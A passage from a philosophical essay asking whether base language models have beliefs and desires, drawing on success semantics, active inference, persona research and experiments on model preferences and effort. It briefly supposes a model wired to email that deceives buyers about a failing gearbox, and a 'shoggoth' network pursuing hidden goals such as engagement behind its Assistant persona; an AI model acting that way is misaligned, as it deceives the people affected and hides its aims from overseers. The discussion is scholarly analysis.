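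Both explanations are compatible with ordinary prediction. A document that has already repeated a sentence three times probably contains a fourth copy, so a good predictor should assign a high probability to one. But during generation, the earlier copies may have come from the model's own mistakes, and the model still uses them as evidence about the document. This would produce a loop even if the model had no preference for predictable text.

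A more direct test would use openings that are equally common in real text but differ in how predictable the rest is, like A and B. Researchers could train a small model on such texts, sample from its unaltered probabilities, and count how often it produced the easier opening. If it consistently produced B more often than A, even after more training, that would be hard to explain as prediction. Loops don't allow this comparison, because once a loop is under way, repetition is both the most predictable continuation and the one a good predictor should expect.

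### Predictions as goals in active inference

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, there is no sharp distinction between predicting and wanting. The theory holds that living things try to reduce the difference between what they predict they will sense and what they do sense, either by changing their predictions (perception) or by changing the world (action). For example, someone who predicts that her hand will be on the door handle makes the prediction come true by moving her hand there. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that such an agent's preferences, like its beliefs, are probability distributions. The agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and works out which actions would most probably have led there.

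*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies this theory to language models. It treats a model's training text as its sensory input and its generated tokens as its actions. The tokens immediately become input, and the model doesn't distinguish them from text that somebody else wrote. The tokens also affect the wider world, because people publish them, follow the plans in them and feed them into other software. Some of the results end up in the training text of later models, so a model's predictions have at least one way they could make the world's text more like what the model predicts.

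Kulveit and colleagues present this partly as a reply to Pezzulo and colleagues, who had argued that living things learn their models of the world by acting in it with a purpose, and that this gives their knowledge a meaning which generative AI lacks. Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is mostly one of degree. Language models lacked a fast loop from action back to learning, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. The loop could get faster if developers trained new models on text written by old ones, used conversations to train later versions, or updated a model continuously while people were using it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to fit their own predictions.

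The theory doesn't clearly imply that a base model should steer towards easy text. In the example with two openings, the model gives A and B a probability of one half each. If it wanted each text to be as unsurprising as possible, it would always write B. But if its predictions are also its preferences, it might want its texts as a whole to match those predictions, and then it should write A and B equally often, as ordinary sampling does. On this reading, the preference makes no difference to what the model writes. It also can't be a basic desire in Whyte's sense, because we can't say what would fulfil it without knowing what the model predicts.

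Training a new model on an earlier model's text doesn't by itself reward steering, because the text is already fixed and the loss rewards only predicting it. The text may still become more predictable for reasons unrelated to the models' desires. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.6, and users halve the temperature, which squares the odds. They then get B about 69% of the time. If the next model learns only from that text, and its users also halve the temperature, they will get B about 84% of the time. The users' setting pushes the text towards B. Even if a series of models did come to steer, the desire might belong to the series rather than to any single model.

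Continuous learning is the most promising case for Kulveit and colleagues, since the model's outputs would then affect the text it learned from next. But if the updates only train the model to predict replies it has already received, they don't reinforce its earlier words for making those replies predictable. (Words that lead to easy replies would produce smaller updates, so a habit of using them might last longer than other habits, though this is speculative.) A system whose updates did reinforce such words might well learn to ask people questions with obvious answers. It would also meet Butlin's condition for agency, but it would no longer be a base model, because its training text would depend on what it wrote.

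## Whether a character's goals or a model's stated preferences count as its desires

Nearly everyone who wrote a base model's training text wanted something, such as to sell a car or win an argument, and novelists wrote about characters who wanted a throne or a divorce. A model that continues such text well must have learned a good deal about what people want. If any of these desires are also the model's own, success semantics could pair them with its beliefs.

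### Inferring a writer from a text

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that learning to predict text leads a model to infer the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. These inferences shape what the model writes, much as a person's intentions shape what they say.

Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which every article is a list of ten statements by one author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers early in an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas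 set these numbers at the start to their average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

These toy authors have beliefs but no desires. Andreas finds something closer to a desire in a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. It separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy, although the network was not trained on star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

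In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. In the game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On this view, the system maintains a range of characters who could have produced the text so far, rather than being one definite character.

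In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the same idea for today's chatbots. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the characters the network writes, but risky to attribute them to the network itself.

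Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a post-trained network also has goals of its own, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals itself. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own ends. In between, a simple mechanism might learn to switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. People usually take the operating-system view of base models. Marks and colleagues mention only in a footnote the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent that predicts text for its own purposes.

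### Whether the model shares the character's goal

Radford's unit seems to meet the desire principle. It combines with the network's information about a pair of trousers to produce praise for them, and we can say what it brings about, namely a favourable review. But the unit could equally be an expectation that the review will be favourable. The planned word "rabbit" raised the same difficulty.

Andreas gives a rough definition for agents in general that favours the second description. He defines a belief as a part of the agent's state that depends strongly on what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that doesn't depend on these observations but strongly affects what the agent does. A thirsty man's belief about where the water is changes when he looks around, while his thirst stays the same. A base model observes only text, so its information about a writer's goal comes entirely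 from the text. By this definition, the state that represents the goal is a belief about the writer, even though it also controls the output.

Stories give another reason to think so. In one example from Marks and colleagues, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself. The model writes that he gives her a lukewarm reference, which it could hardly do without representing what he wants. But the model writes the events of the story as well as David's actions. If it wanted what David wants, it could have the company offer him the job in the next sentence. What it actually writes depends on the kind of story, and in a cautionary tale about ambition, wanting the job so badly makes David less likely to get it. The model's representation of what David wants is therefore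 not a desire for his success, because it leads to his failure as readily as to his success.

It is harder to tell when the model writes only what a character says. Suppose a document begins with a seller's private note. The gearbox of his blue van is failing, a buyer is coming at noon, and he intends to say whatever will get the van sold. Then comes his message to the buyer, which begins "The gearbox is". A good base model will probably give a high probability to a word like "excellent". The belief we read from this depends on the desire we assume:

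- If the model wants the van sold, "excellent" succeeds if the buyer believes it. The model then believes that the buyer will trust the message. This output reveals no belief about the gearbox, since the same words would sell the van if the gearbox were sound.
- If the model wants the buyer to be wrong about the gearbox, "excellent" succeeds only if the buyer trusts the message and the gearbox is *not* excellent. The model then also believes that the gearbox is in poor condition.
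- If the model wants to write what the seller would write, its belief is about the seller, who may not exist.

The seller's desire supports either of the first two readings, but it is odd to attribute that desire to the model. There is no buyer, and the person running the model has read the private note, so the message deceives nobody. A system that wanted to mislead its reader wouldn't expose the lie, but if the text continues, the model may well write that the gearbox failed on the way home and that the buyer took the seller to court.

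Now suppose somebody connects the model to an email account and sends its messages to real buyers. The state that represented the seller's goal now helps to sell a real van. If a buyer offers to bring a mechanic, the model may suggest a different day or mention another interested customer. A dishonest seller would do the same, so a good predictor would also write these replies. Still, if the messages keep adapting to new obstacles in ways that would get the van sold, the state satisfies the desire principle's condition for being a desire. It seems stubborn to deny that it is one, at least while the exchange lasts. Connecting the email account didn't change the network, so the disposition must have been there already.

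Within a single text, the seller can seem to meet Whyte's test for a basic desire. He stops trying to sell the van once he has sold it, and if flattery worked on this buyer, he will probably flatter the next one. A good model will write him this way because people behave this way. But his stronger tendency to flatter ends with the text, and a line such as "Chapter Two: The Mechanic's Story" could end his influence on the output halfway through, whereas a new chapter heading would not end a real person's desire to sell a van.

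### The instability objection

Goldstein and Levinstein (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026) credit Shanahan and others with an objection based on this dependence on the text, and call it potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many different means. A person who wants to be rich will pursue money at work, at home and on holiday, but a model that writes as a miser in one text can write as a saint in the next.

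Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is to accept the instability and treat each session as a separate agent. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another instance is writing a poem. Both tasks are difficult, so if each instance does its task well, the best explanation may be its beliefs and desires. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied behaviour. The model's beliefs may then be stable too, and some of its conflicting answers may be lies.

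Pleasing the user is a plausible goal for a chatbot, but a base model has not been trained on people's ratings, and often it has no user who affects its text. The obvious stable goals for a base model are low loss and writing what the writer would write, and both face the difficulties already discussed. They also would not support the suggestion about lying. A model that wanted to match each writer could write as both the miser and the saint without trying to deceive anyone.

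Treating each session as an agent works better for a base model, but a session isn't always a small enough unit. One text may contain both the seller and the buyer, who want different prices and believe different things about the gearbox. We would need a separate agent for each character. Andreas accepts this for beliefs. He says we shouldn't expect a model trained on people who disagree to have beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs exist only for the individuals it is writing. If we draw two articles from his network, there is about a 20% chance that one fits an A-type author and the other a B-type author (2 × 0.31 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20).

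It is also unclear when such an agent begins to exist. Andreas points out that a model doesn't start out committed to any set of beliefs. Each token that the code draws adds information about the writer, which constrains what follows. For example, if a text opens with "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the code draws "sentient", the model has to continue as a writer who believes that rutabagas are sentient. A different draw could have led to a writer with ordinary beliefs about vegetables. Before the draw, nobody had either set of beliefs and desires, so neither set can explain why the code drew that token. A desire that begins with a random draw might still be real, since people also acquire desires by accident.

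If the agents are characters, the beliefs that success semantics identifies belong to those characters too. The seller's belief about his gearbox is then not the model's belief, just as Sherlock Holmes's beliefs are not the beliefs of a printed book. The comparison slightly understates what the model can do, because Holmes can't respond to a question that Conan Doyle never wrote, whereas the seller can respond to any email. A character in a model therefore has dispositions, which the belief and desire principles require. This makes it easier to attribute beliefs to the character, but it isn't a reason to attribute them to the model that writes the character.

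### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes just one desire to a language model. He adopts Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent lets us predict its behaviour in ways we otherwise couldn't. This view doesn't require any particular internal state, and Frankish chose it because it gives language models the best chance of qualifying.

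Frankish asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, such as where he was married, whether he was in Rome on his wedding day, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where he was married. The answers consistently pointed to Berdychiv in Ukraine. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there. By this standard, ChatGPT has millions of beliefs.

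Explaining why a language model says anything also requires a desire. People speak because they want to inform, persuade or comfort someone, and these wants come from the needs of social animals. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to attribute such wants to it. He compares it to a chess computer, which we can treat as wanting to play chess without supposing that it enjoys winning. ChatGPT similarly wants to play the "chat game", in which a good move is a reply that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation: informative, relevant, clear, and either true or well supported. On this view, language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

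Frankish writes about models connected to a chatbot. A base model plays the chat game badly, since it may respond to a question with more questions. He considers whether a model's goal might be to predict the next word, but rejects this because we would have to attribute very detailed beliefs about word sequences that wouldn't help us predict anything. We could attribute a broader goal to a base model, such as continuing documents plausibly. But a plausible continuation needn't be true, so this goal lacks the one rule of the chat game that connected ChatGPT's answers to Balzac's actual wedding.

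Frankish considers the alternative that the model believes only that saying "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" would be a good move in the chat game, but he suspects that this is just another description of the same pattern. For success semantics, however, the two beliefs are different. If every biography of Balzac were wrong about the wedding, the sentence would still be well supported, so saying it would still be a good move, and ChatGPT's action would succeed even though its supposed belief about Balzac was false. So a desire to play the chat game gives ChatGPT a belief about what it is appropriate to say, but a belief about Balzac would require some further desire.

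### Preferences measured by paired choices

Instead of inferring a desire from what a system was trained to do, we can ask it to choose. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). In paired-choice elicitation, a researcher repeatedly gives a model two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas and funding a school, and asks which it prefers. The researcher then looks for a set of numbers, called utilities, that accounts for the choices. The method assumes that the value of an outcome to the model varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses X over Y is then

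P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If X's average is one unit above Y's, and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose X about 84% of the time.

The choices of post-trained models fit such rankings well, and the rankings include preferences that nobody intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Ramsey also measured desires by choices, but these rankings aren't enough to establish the desires that success semantics needs, because answering "the pandas" doesn't save any pandas. The model might want pandas to survive, or it might only have a consistent habit of answering such questions in a certain way. The desire principle gives us a way to tell the difference. If the model wants to save the pandas and believes that writing a good essay would save them, it should write a better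 essay.

### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven post-trained models. They first measured each model's preferences among four kinds of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The resulting utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%.

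They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was the best. The researchers gave a model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

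If preferred outcomes made no difference, the work done for them would win half the time. Across 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, it won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. A bigger difference in utility had no clear effect either. The slope of the win rate against that difference was 0.0040 (95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203), which is compatible with a slight rise or a slight fall. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the work compared with offering nothing.

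The models did better work when given other prompts, so they had room to improve, and the panel could detect it when they did. When the researchers plainly told the models to make the greatest possible effort, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, with reliable gains in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model a "world-class" essayist or translator instead of a "skilled" one raised the win rate to 61.2%.

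The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case they could want the pandas to survive and still have no reason to write a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman partly answer this objection. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the models' work beat work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so the models did take account of the promise. But post-training teaches models to avoid helping with harmful things, and a mention of harm might lower the quality of their work whether or not they believe it will happen. The result shows that the models responded to the sentence about the sponsor, but not that they believed it.

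The effect of "world-class" suggests a different explanation of how prompts change the quality of the work. Text that introduces a world-class essayist is usually followed by a better essay than text that introduces a skilled one, so a model that writes as the character in the prompt should do better with the first introduction, even if it has no desire to win. The exhortation may work in the same way, although these models were also trained to follow instructions.

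### Evidence that preferences affect behaviour

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reach a more positive conclusion. They asked five post-trained models how motivated they were, from 0 to 100, to do a wide range of tasks. When they asked again, the ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88. Models that reported more motivation for a task tended to do it better, with average correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between motivation and overall performance, similar to what psychologists find in people. When a model had to choose one of two tasks and then do it, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher in a separate session.

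The correlation with performance is weak evidence of desire because the tasks differ. The models gave high ratings to explaining computer code and low ratings to tasks like counting from one to a billion, which no chatbot could finish. A model could produce such ratings by estimating how well it would do, without caring about either task. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

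The choices are better evidence. Choosing a task causes the model to do it, so a state that reliably leads to such choices comes closer to meeting the desire principle than an answer about pandas does. Nahum and colleagues also found that models were more likely to choose a task when the prompt promised a $1,000 reward for it. Once models had started a task, encouragement and rewards improved their work only in some cases, but telling them the task was pointless reliably made their work worse. One of these discouraging prompts said that there was "no point in trying hard", so the model may have been doing what it was told.

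*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive it. This result is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's. Persistence is a kind of effort, and a preference may have more opportunities to affect behaviour in a task with many steps than in a single essay. But models may also give up sooner when the recipient is one they were trained not to help. Zhou and Ackerman describe similarly mixed results from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had little consistent effect on how well the models did tasks.

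Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared answers to standard questionnaires with choices in strategic games. Models appeared to give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. So post-trained models seem to have some preferences that affect what they choose, but we can't tell from a consistent ranking which of these preferences would affect anything else.

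### How to test a base model

Zhou and Ackerman tested only post-trained models, as did Nahum and colleagues. The one relevant result for a base model comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks to give an AI system. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes one of the tasks, such as working out a probability with dice, and dislikes the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the base model had to continue it.

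In one version, the post-trained model wrote "heads", which led to the dice, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same bias across 50 versions, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. Its base model typically gave each side about a 50% probability.

This experiment avoids the difficulty with David's story because the Assistant doesn't control the user's coin. A system that only predicted what the Assistant would do should still treat the coin as fair. The post-trained model's bias therefore suggests that its preferences affect its text even when it isn't writing as the Assistant, although Marks and colleagues note that the character's traits may just have spread to everything the model writes. The base model showed no such bias, but the experiment used the preferences of the post-trained model, so it can't rule out that the base model has different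 ones.

Researchers could look for these by writing a choice into a diary and letting the model finish the entry. As with Ramsey's gambles, the answer might be the diarist's rather than the model's, so they would have to repeat the choice with many diarists, such as a zookeeper, an accountant, and a farmer whose crops elephants have trampled. If the preference for saving elephants changed with the diarist, it would belong to the characters. If it stayed the same with all of them, it could be the model's own, or one that nearly all diarists share.

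The effort experiment would need a bigger change. Better work for a preferred outcome would have been evidence of a desire in a post-trained model, but it might not be in a base model, because people often write better when they care about the prize, and a good predictor should reproduce this. The researchers would need to offer an outcome that the model seemed to prefer across many diarists but the writer in the prompt didn't care about.

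Coin tosses are probably the better test, provided they appear in text such as the minutes of a meeting. In adventure stories the hero tends to win the toss, so a model that favoured the hero might only be predicting the story. Suppose a set of minutes records that a fair coin will decide whether a charity's money goes to elephants or to a new car park, but ends before the result. If each result is equally common in real minutes, a model that only predicts should assign a probability of about 0.5 to the elephants getting the money. If the model consistently assigned 0.6, regardless of who took the minutes and which side of the coin stood for elephants, prediction alone would not explain the difference.

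## Whether a model without desires can have beliefs

Suppose that the base model wants neither low loss nor predictable text, that the characters' goals belong only to the characters, and that the coin tosses come out even. The model then has no desires, and on a strict reading of success semantics it has no beliefs either, even if it can write a lot about Australia.

### The belief principle without desires

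Stalnaker paired his definition of belief with one of desire, on which someone who desires that P is disposed to do what would probably make P true if their beliefs were correct. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes both definitions and Stalnaker's description of belief and desire as "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent". Each definition mentions the other state, so a system can't have one without the other. Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 definition, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, is a little less demanding. On her account, someone believes that S if, given their circumstances, desires and needs, they are disposed to act as if S were the case. But what counts as acting as if it were raining, for example, depends on what one wants or needs, and a base model seems to have no needs.

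This example shows how desires fix the content of a belief, and what happens without them. Suppose Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are the only possible capitals of Australia, and some state of a traveller's brain is about which of them is the capital.

- She wants to hold a meeting away from the capital, and the state leads her to book a room in Melbourne. This succeeds if the capital is Canberra or Sydney.
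- She wants a photograph of a large city that isn't the capital, and the state leads her to photograph Sydney. This succeeds if the capital is Canberra or Melbourne.

Both actions succeed only if the capital is Canberra, so that is what she believes. If she didn't want the photograph, the state could equally be a belief that the capital is Sydney. If she didn't want the meeting either, nothing would exclude Melbourne. The test we have been applying is:

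P is a possible content of a state if, for every desire D the agent has, the action that the state and D together cause would fulfil D if P were true.

When the agent has no desires, every proposition passes this test vacuously, because there are no desires to test it against. "Canberra is the capital" passes, and so do "Sydney is the capital" and "Australia has no capital". We could require the agent to have at least one desire, but then no proposition would pass. Either way, the state has no particular content. Stalnaker's clause about the agent's other beliefs doesn't help, because the contents of those beliefs are equally undetermined.

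### Content from causes

Stalnaker himself had a second source of content. As Stanley explains, Stalnaker's belief principle describes only the forward-looking side of belief, what a belief disposes someone to do. On the backward-looking side, someone under optimal conditions believes that P only if P is true, and believes it because of P or something that entails P. Stalnaker called this relation "indication", and a tree's rings indicate its age in the same way. Causal connections with the world give a belief its content, and its connection with action, through desire, makes it a belief rather than another kind of representation.

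The emptiness result is therefore a problem for success semantics as a theory of content, but not for Stalnaker's whole account. On his account, a base model with no desires could have a state that represented Canberra as the capital of Australia, but that state wouldn't be a belief, just as a tree has no beliefs about its age.

It is less clear that indication would give the model's state content about Australia. People write that Canberra is the capital because it is, and training on their text leaves the network in a state that indicates something about both the text and the country. We could choose between the two by defining optimal conditions as those in which the training text is true. But Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes, required that a theory of this kind specify its conditions without using notions like meaning and truth, since it has to explain them. This problem seems less serious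 for a language model than for a person, because the writers' words already have meanings. A theory of the model's states could use those meanings if it explained the writers' beliefs in some other way.

Indication also distinguishes poorly between mathematical truths. Stalnaker treated a content as a division of the ways the world could be. Both 7 × 8 = 56 and 9 × 6 = 54 hold in every one of those ways, so they have the same content, although a model may well get one right and the other wrong.

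### The Weather Watchers

Some philosophers think belief doesn't need a connection with action. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that spend their lives fixed to one spot, observing the weather. They have beliefs about it, hope for sunshine and feel pleased when it comes. But their bodies can't do anything, and they have no disposition to try.

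The story was an argument about desire. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, says it was meant mainly to refute the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, and thinks it succeeds. Sports fans can also want their team to win without supposing that they can affect the result. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, imagines a man who wants a distant planet's chemistry to match his friend's theory because he wants his friend to be right, though he can do nothing about the chemistry.

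The Weather Watchers always have desires but lack behaviour, so they are not an example of belief without desire. A base model is in nearly the opposite position, since it produces output whenever somebody runs it but may have no desires.

Strawson thought that wanting was essentially connected with pleasure, so Roughley extends the story to "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but feel nothing either way. Roughley thinks they could still want things, because he takes wanting to be the attitude someone might express by saying "Let it be the case that p". He does not think they could want anything without the capacity for belief, since wanting things to be a certain way requires some idea of how things are. He adds that belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

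We could test this last claim by removing the creatures' standards as well. They would still register that it was raining and expect puddles, but would not prefer any kind of weather. Many people would probably say that these creatures still believed it was raining. If they are right, belief is possible without desire. But the creatures see and feel the rain, which may be why crediting them with beliefs seems so natural, whereas a base model has only text and perhaps no experience at all.

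The story also stipulates what the watchers believe without explaining what gives their beliefs that content. Something other than their behaviour must make a certain state a belief about rain and not about wind. The obvious answer is that rain causes the state. If so, the case would favour a causal theory of content, such as the backward-looking half of Stalnaker's, over success semantics.

Someone who accepts success semantics can answer that the belief principle, as stated, gives only a sufficient condition for being a belief, so there may be other beliefs that don't meet it. This saves the principle, but the theory then covers only some beliefs and leaves open whether a base model has any of the others. A bolder answer is that the Weather Watchers do have the right dispositions, because with legs they would walk towards the sunshine. Strawson had already ruled this out by holding that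 the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can't include turning it into an agent. Otherwise, as Milligan points out, a pile of the chemicals in an opera lover's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would do so if somebody arranged it into an opera lover.

### Dispositions to combine with absent desires

Strawson's rule matters for base models because the belief principle is about dispositions, and a disposition can exist without ever being exercised. Salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble, and a sleeping woman still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, though she may have no desire to which this is relevant. On a dispositional reading of the principle, a state is a belief that P if it *would* combine with desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil them if P were true. The system need not have any desires yet.

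Considering every desire that the system might have avoids the emptiness result, but there are many ways to add a desire. Suppose an engineer connects a base model to a machine whose goal is to reach Australia's capital, and wires it so that the state that favours "Canberra" sends the machine to Sydney. The state then causes behaviour that would fulfil the goal if Sydney were the capital, so it would count as a belief that Sydney is the capital. If we allow any wiring, the state can be a belief in anything, and its content is as open as before. The added desire must therefore use the state in the way that the network already uses it.

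Milligan would exclude more than Strawson does. He argues that changes in what an agent thinks desirable, or in which acts the agent thinks would bring it about, can't count as triggers of a disposition to act. Perhaps Gandhi would have tried to murder people if he had come to think it desirable, but it would be absurd to conclude that he was disposed to do so. At most, he was disposed to acquire that disposition. This rule would presumably also prevent us from asking what a base model would do with a new goal.

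But the rule seems too strict for belief. If the sleeping woman wakes up wanting to see the Australian parliament, she will book a flight to Canberra. Milligan is right that she was not disposed to fly there while she was asleep. But her belief was ready to guide whatever desires she came to have, and the belief principle is about this readiness. (Milligan reports that Michael Smith, replying to Strawson in 1998, thought the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire it a quibble.) Strawson's own rule is harder to avoid, because the woman was an agent all along and, on the present assumption, the base model isn't one.

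### A flight-booking system

Suppose a company builds a flight-booking program on the base model from the Australia example without changing the model's weights. The program stores each client's request as a goal. For a client who must be in Australia's capital by Tuesday, the program writes the beginning of a travel agent's record, ending with "Destination airport:", and lets the model continue. It then buys a ticket to whichever city the model names.

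The model gives its highest probability to "Canberra", and the program buys a ticket there. This gets the client to the capital if Canberra is the capital. Another client wants to hold a conference anywhere except the capital, and the same network state leads the model to suggest Melbourne. The belief principle now applies, and under it the state is a belief that Canberra is the capital.

*AI Wellbeing* describes real systems with a similar design. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a file of memories and a written description that included its goals. A program passed the relevant parts to GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, which wrote the agent's plans. One agent, whose goal was to organise a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. *AI Wellbeing* takes the sentences in the memory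 file as the best candidates for an agent's beliefs, and the stated goals as the best candidates for its desires. The booking system also has a stored goal, but no file contains the fact that Canberra is the capital, so that fact has to come from the network.

The client's request may have revealed a belief that the base model already had, or it may have created one. The request changed neither the weights nor the state's effect on the model's output, which suggests that the belief was already there. But a road atlas also combines with a traveller's goals, and nobody thinks that planning a trip turns the atlas's entries into beliefs, since the belief belongs to the traveller.

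The comparison with an atlas isn't quite fair. A traveller has to read the atlas, understand it and work out where to go. The booking program only copies a city's name into a form, after the network has worked out that someone who wants to avoid the capital could go to Melbourne. So the network does part of what the traveller does, as well as what the atlas does.

The company also affects how the system acts. If the model kept the probabilities it had after the plain prompt, a program that sampled tokens from them would send 35% of the first kind of client to Sydney. The company will presumably make the program choose the most probable city instead, so the system will act as if it were certain, even though the network gives some probability to other cities.

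The added goal also affects the content of the belief. A second company uses the same base model in a keyboard app that suggests the next word to save people typing. When someone types "The capital of Australia is", the app suggests "Canberra". The suggestion succeeds if the person was about to type "Canberra", whatever the capital really is. The same state that was a belief about Australia under the booking goal is therefore a belief about what the person will write under the keyboard goal.

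A person could do both jobs with two beliefs, that Canberra is Australia's capital and that people usually write the truth about capitals. If the network keeps its information about Australia separate from its information about writers, the booking goal picks out content that was already there. But if the network has only a single tendency to continue certain words with "Canberra", the goal gives that tendency new content.

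### Evidence that a goal reveals a belief

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by finding the state in the base model, before adding any goal, altering it so that the plain prompt produces "Sydney", and then running the booking system on the altered network. If the state carries information about Australia, the system should now send clients who need the capital to Sydney and clients who want to avoid the capital somewhere else, possibly Canberra. If the alteration only promoted the word "Sydney", the system would tend to send both kinds of client there.

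The prompt "Tourists often wrongly say that the capital of Australia is" provides another check. A network whose information about Australia had changed should no longer favour "Sydney", since that would no longer be a mistake. It might name Melbourne, or even Canberra.

The amount of training the new goal required would also matter. If a sentence describing the goal is enough, even for goals that people seldom write about, the network was already able to use its information for such goals. If the company had to train it on thousands of bookings for each new kind of request, the training may have created the connection between information and action, and perhaps the belief too.

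Post-training raises the same question but is harder to study because it changes the weights. One test would use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Researchers would train the probe to separate true statements from false ones in a base model, then apply it unchanged to the post-trained version. If half the statements were true, accuracy well above 50% on new subjects would suggest that the representation had survived. The false statements would have to include popular errors, such as the one about Sydney. Otherwise the probe might be detecting how often people write a statement instead of whether it is true.

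A good score wouldn't show that the post-trained model used the representation, so the researchers would also have to alter the representation and see whether the model's answers changed. Even if they did, the representation that survived post-training might not have been a belief in the base model. As the flight-booking example suggests, a representation can stay the same while something else changes whether it counts as a belief.

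### Truth as the missing ingredient

Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training can change a representation's status in this way, but for a reason unrelated to desires. In their view, a base model's states lack truth as a standard, and human feedback can supply it. They add that a false but simple picture of the world might be the most efficient way to predict some body of text.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest two ways besides human feedback to make truth a standard for a model's states. Developers could connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera, or they could train it on text chosen because it is true, not text that just happens to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that even human feedback may be only indirectly connected to truth, since raters reward what they believe.

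It is easy to run this argument together with the one about missing desires, because rewarding truthful answers might both make truth a standard and lead a model to want something. Other cases separate them:

- Developers train a base model on an encyclopedia whose every entry they have checked, so that the model will represent the world accurately. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, it is arguable that this model has beliefs. It has no more desires than any other base model, so by the strict reading of success semantics it has none.
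- The flight-booking system has a goal, so success semantics can find beliefs in it. But nobody has trained the network for truth, and its states still have the standard that pretraining gave them, unless putting a network to a new use is enough to change what its states are supposed to do.

The argument about truth has an odd consequence that the argument about desires avoids. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same text in the same order, but one chose the text because it was true and the other because it was free. The resulting weights are the same, yet under the argument about truth, only the first network could have beliefs. Success semantics treats the two networks alike, since neither company gave its network desires.

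Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, and their formula doesn't mention desires. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to yes, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Calling this total A, and the total for replies that amount to no D,

strength of belief in p = A / (A + D)

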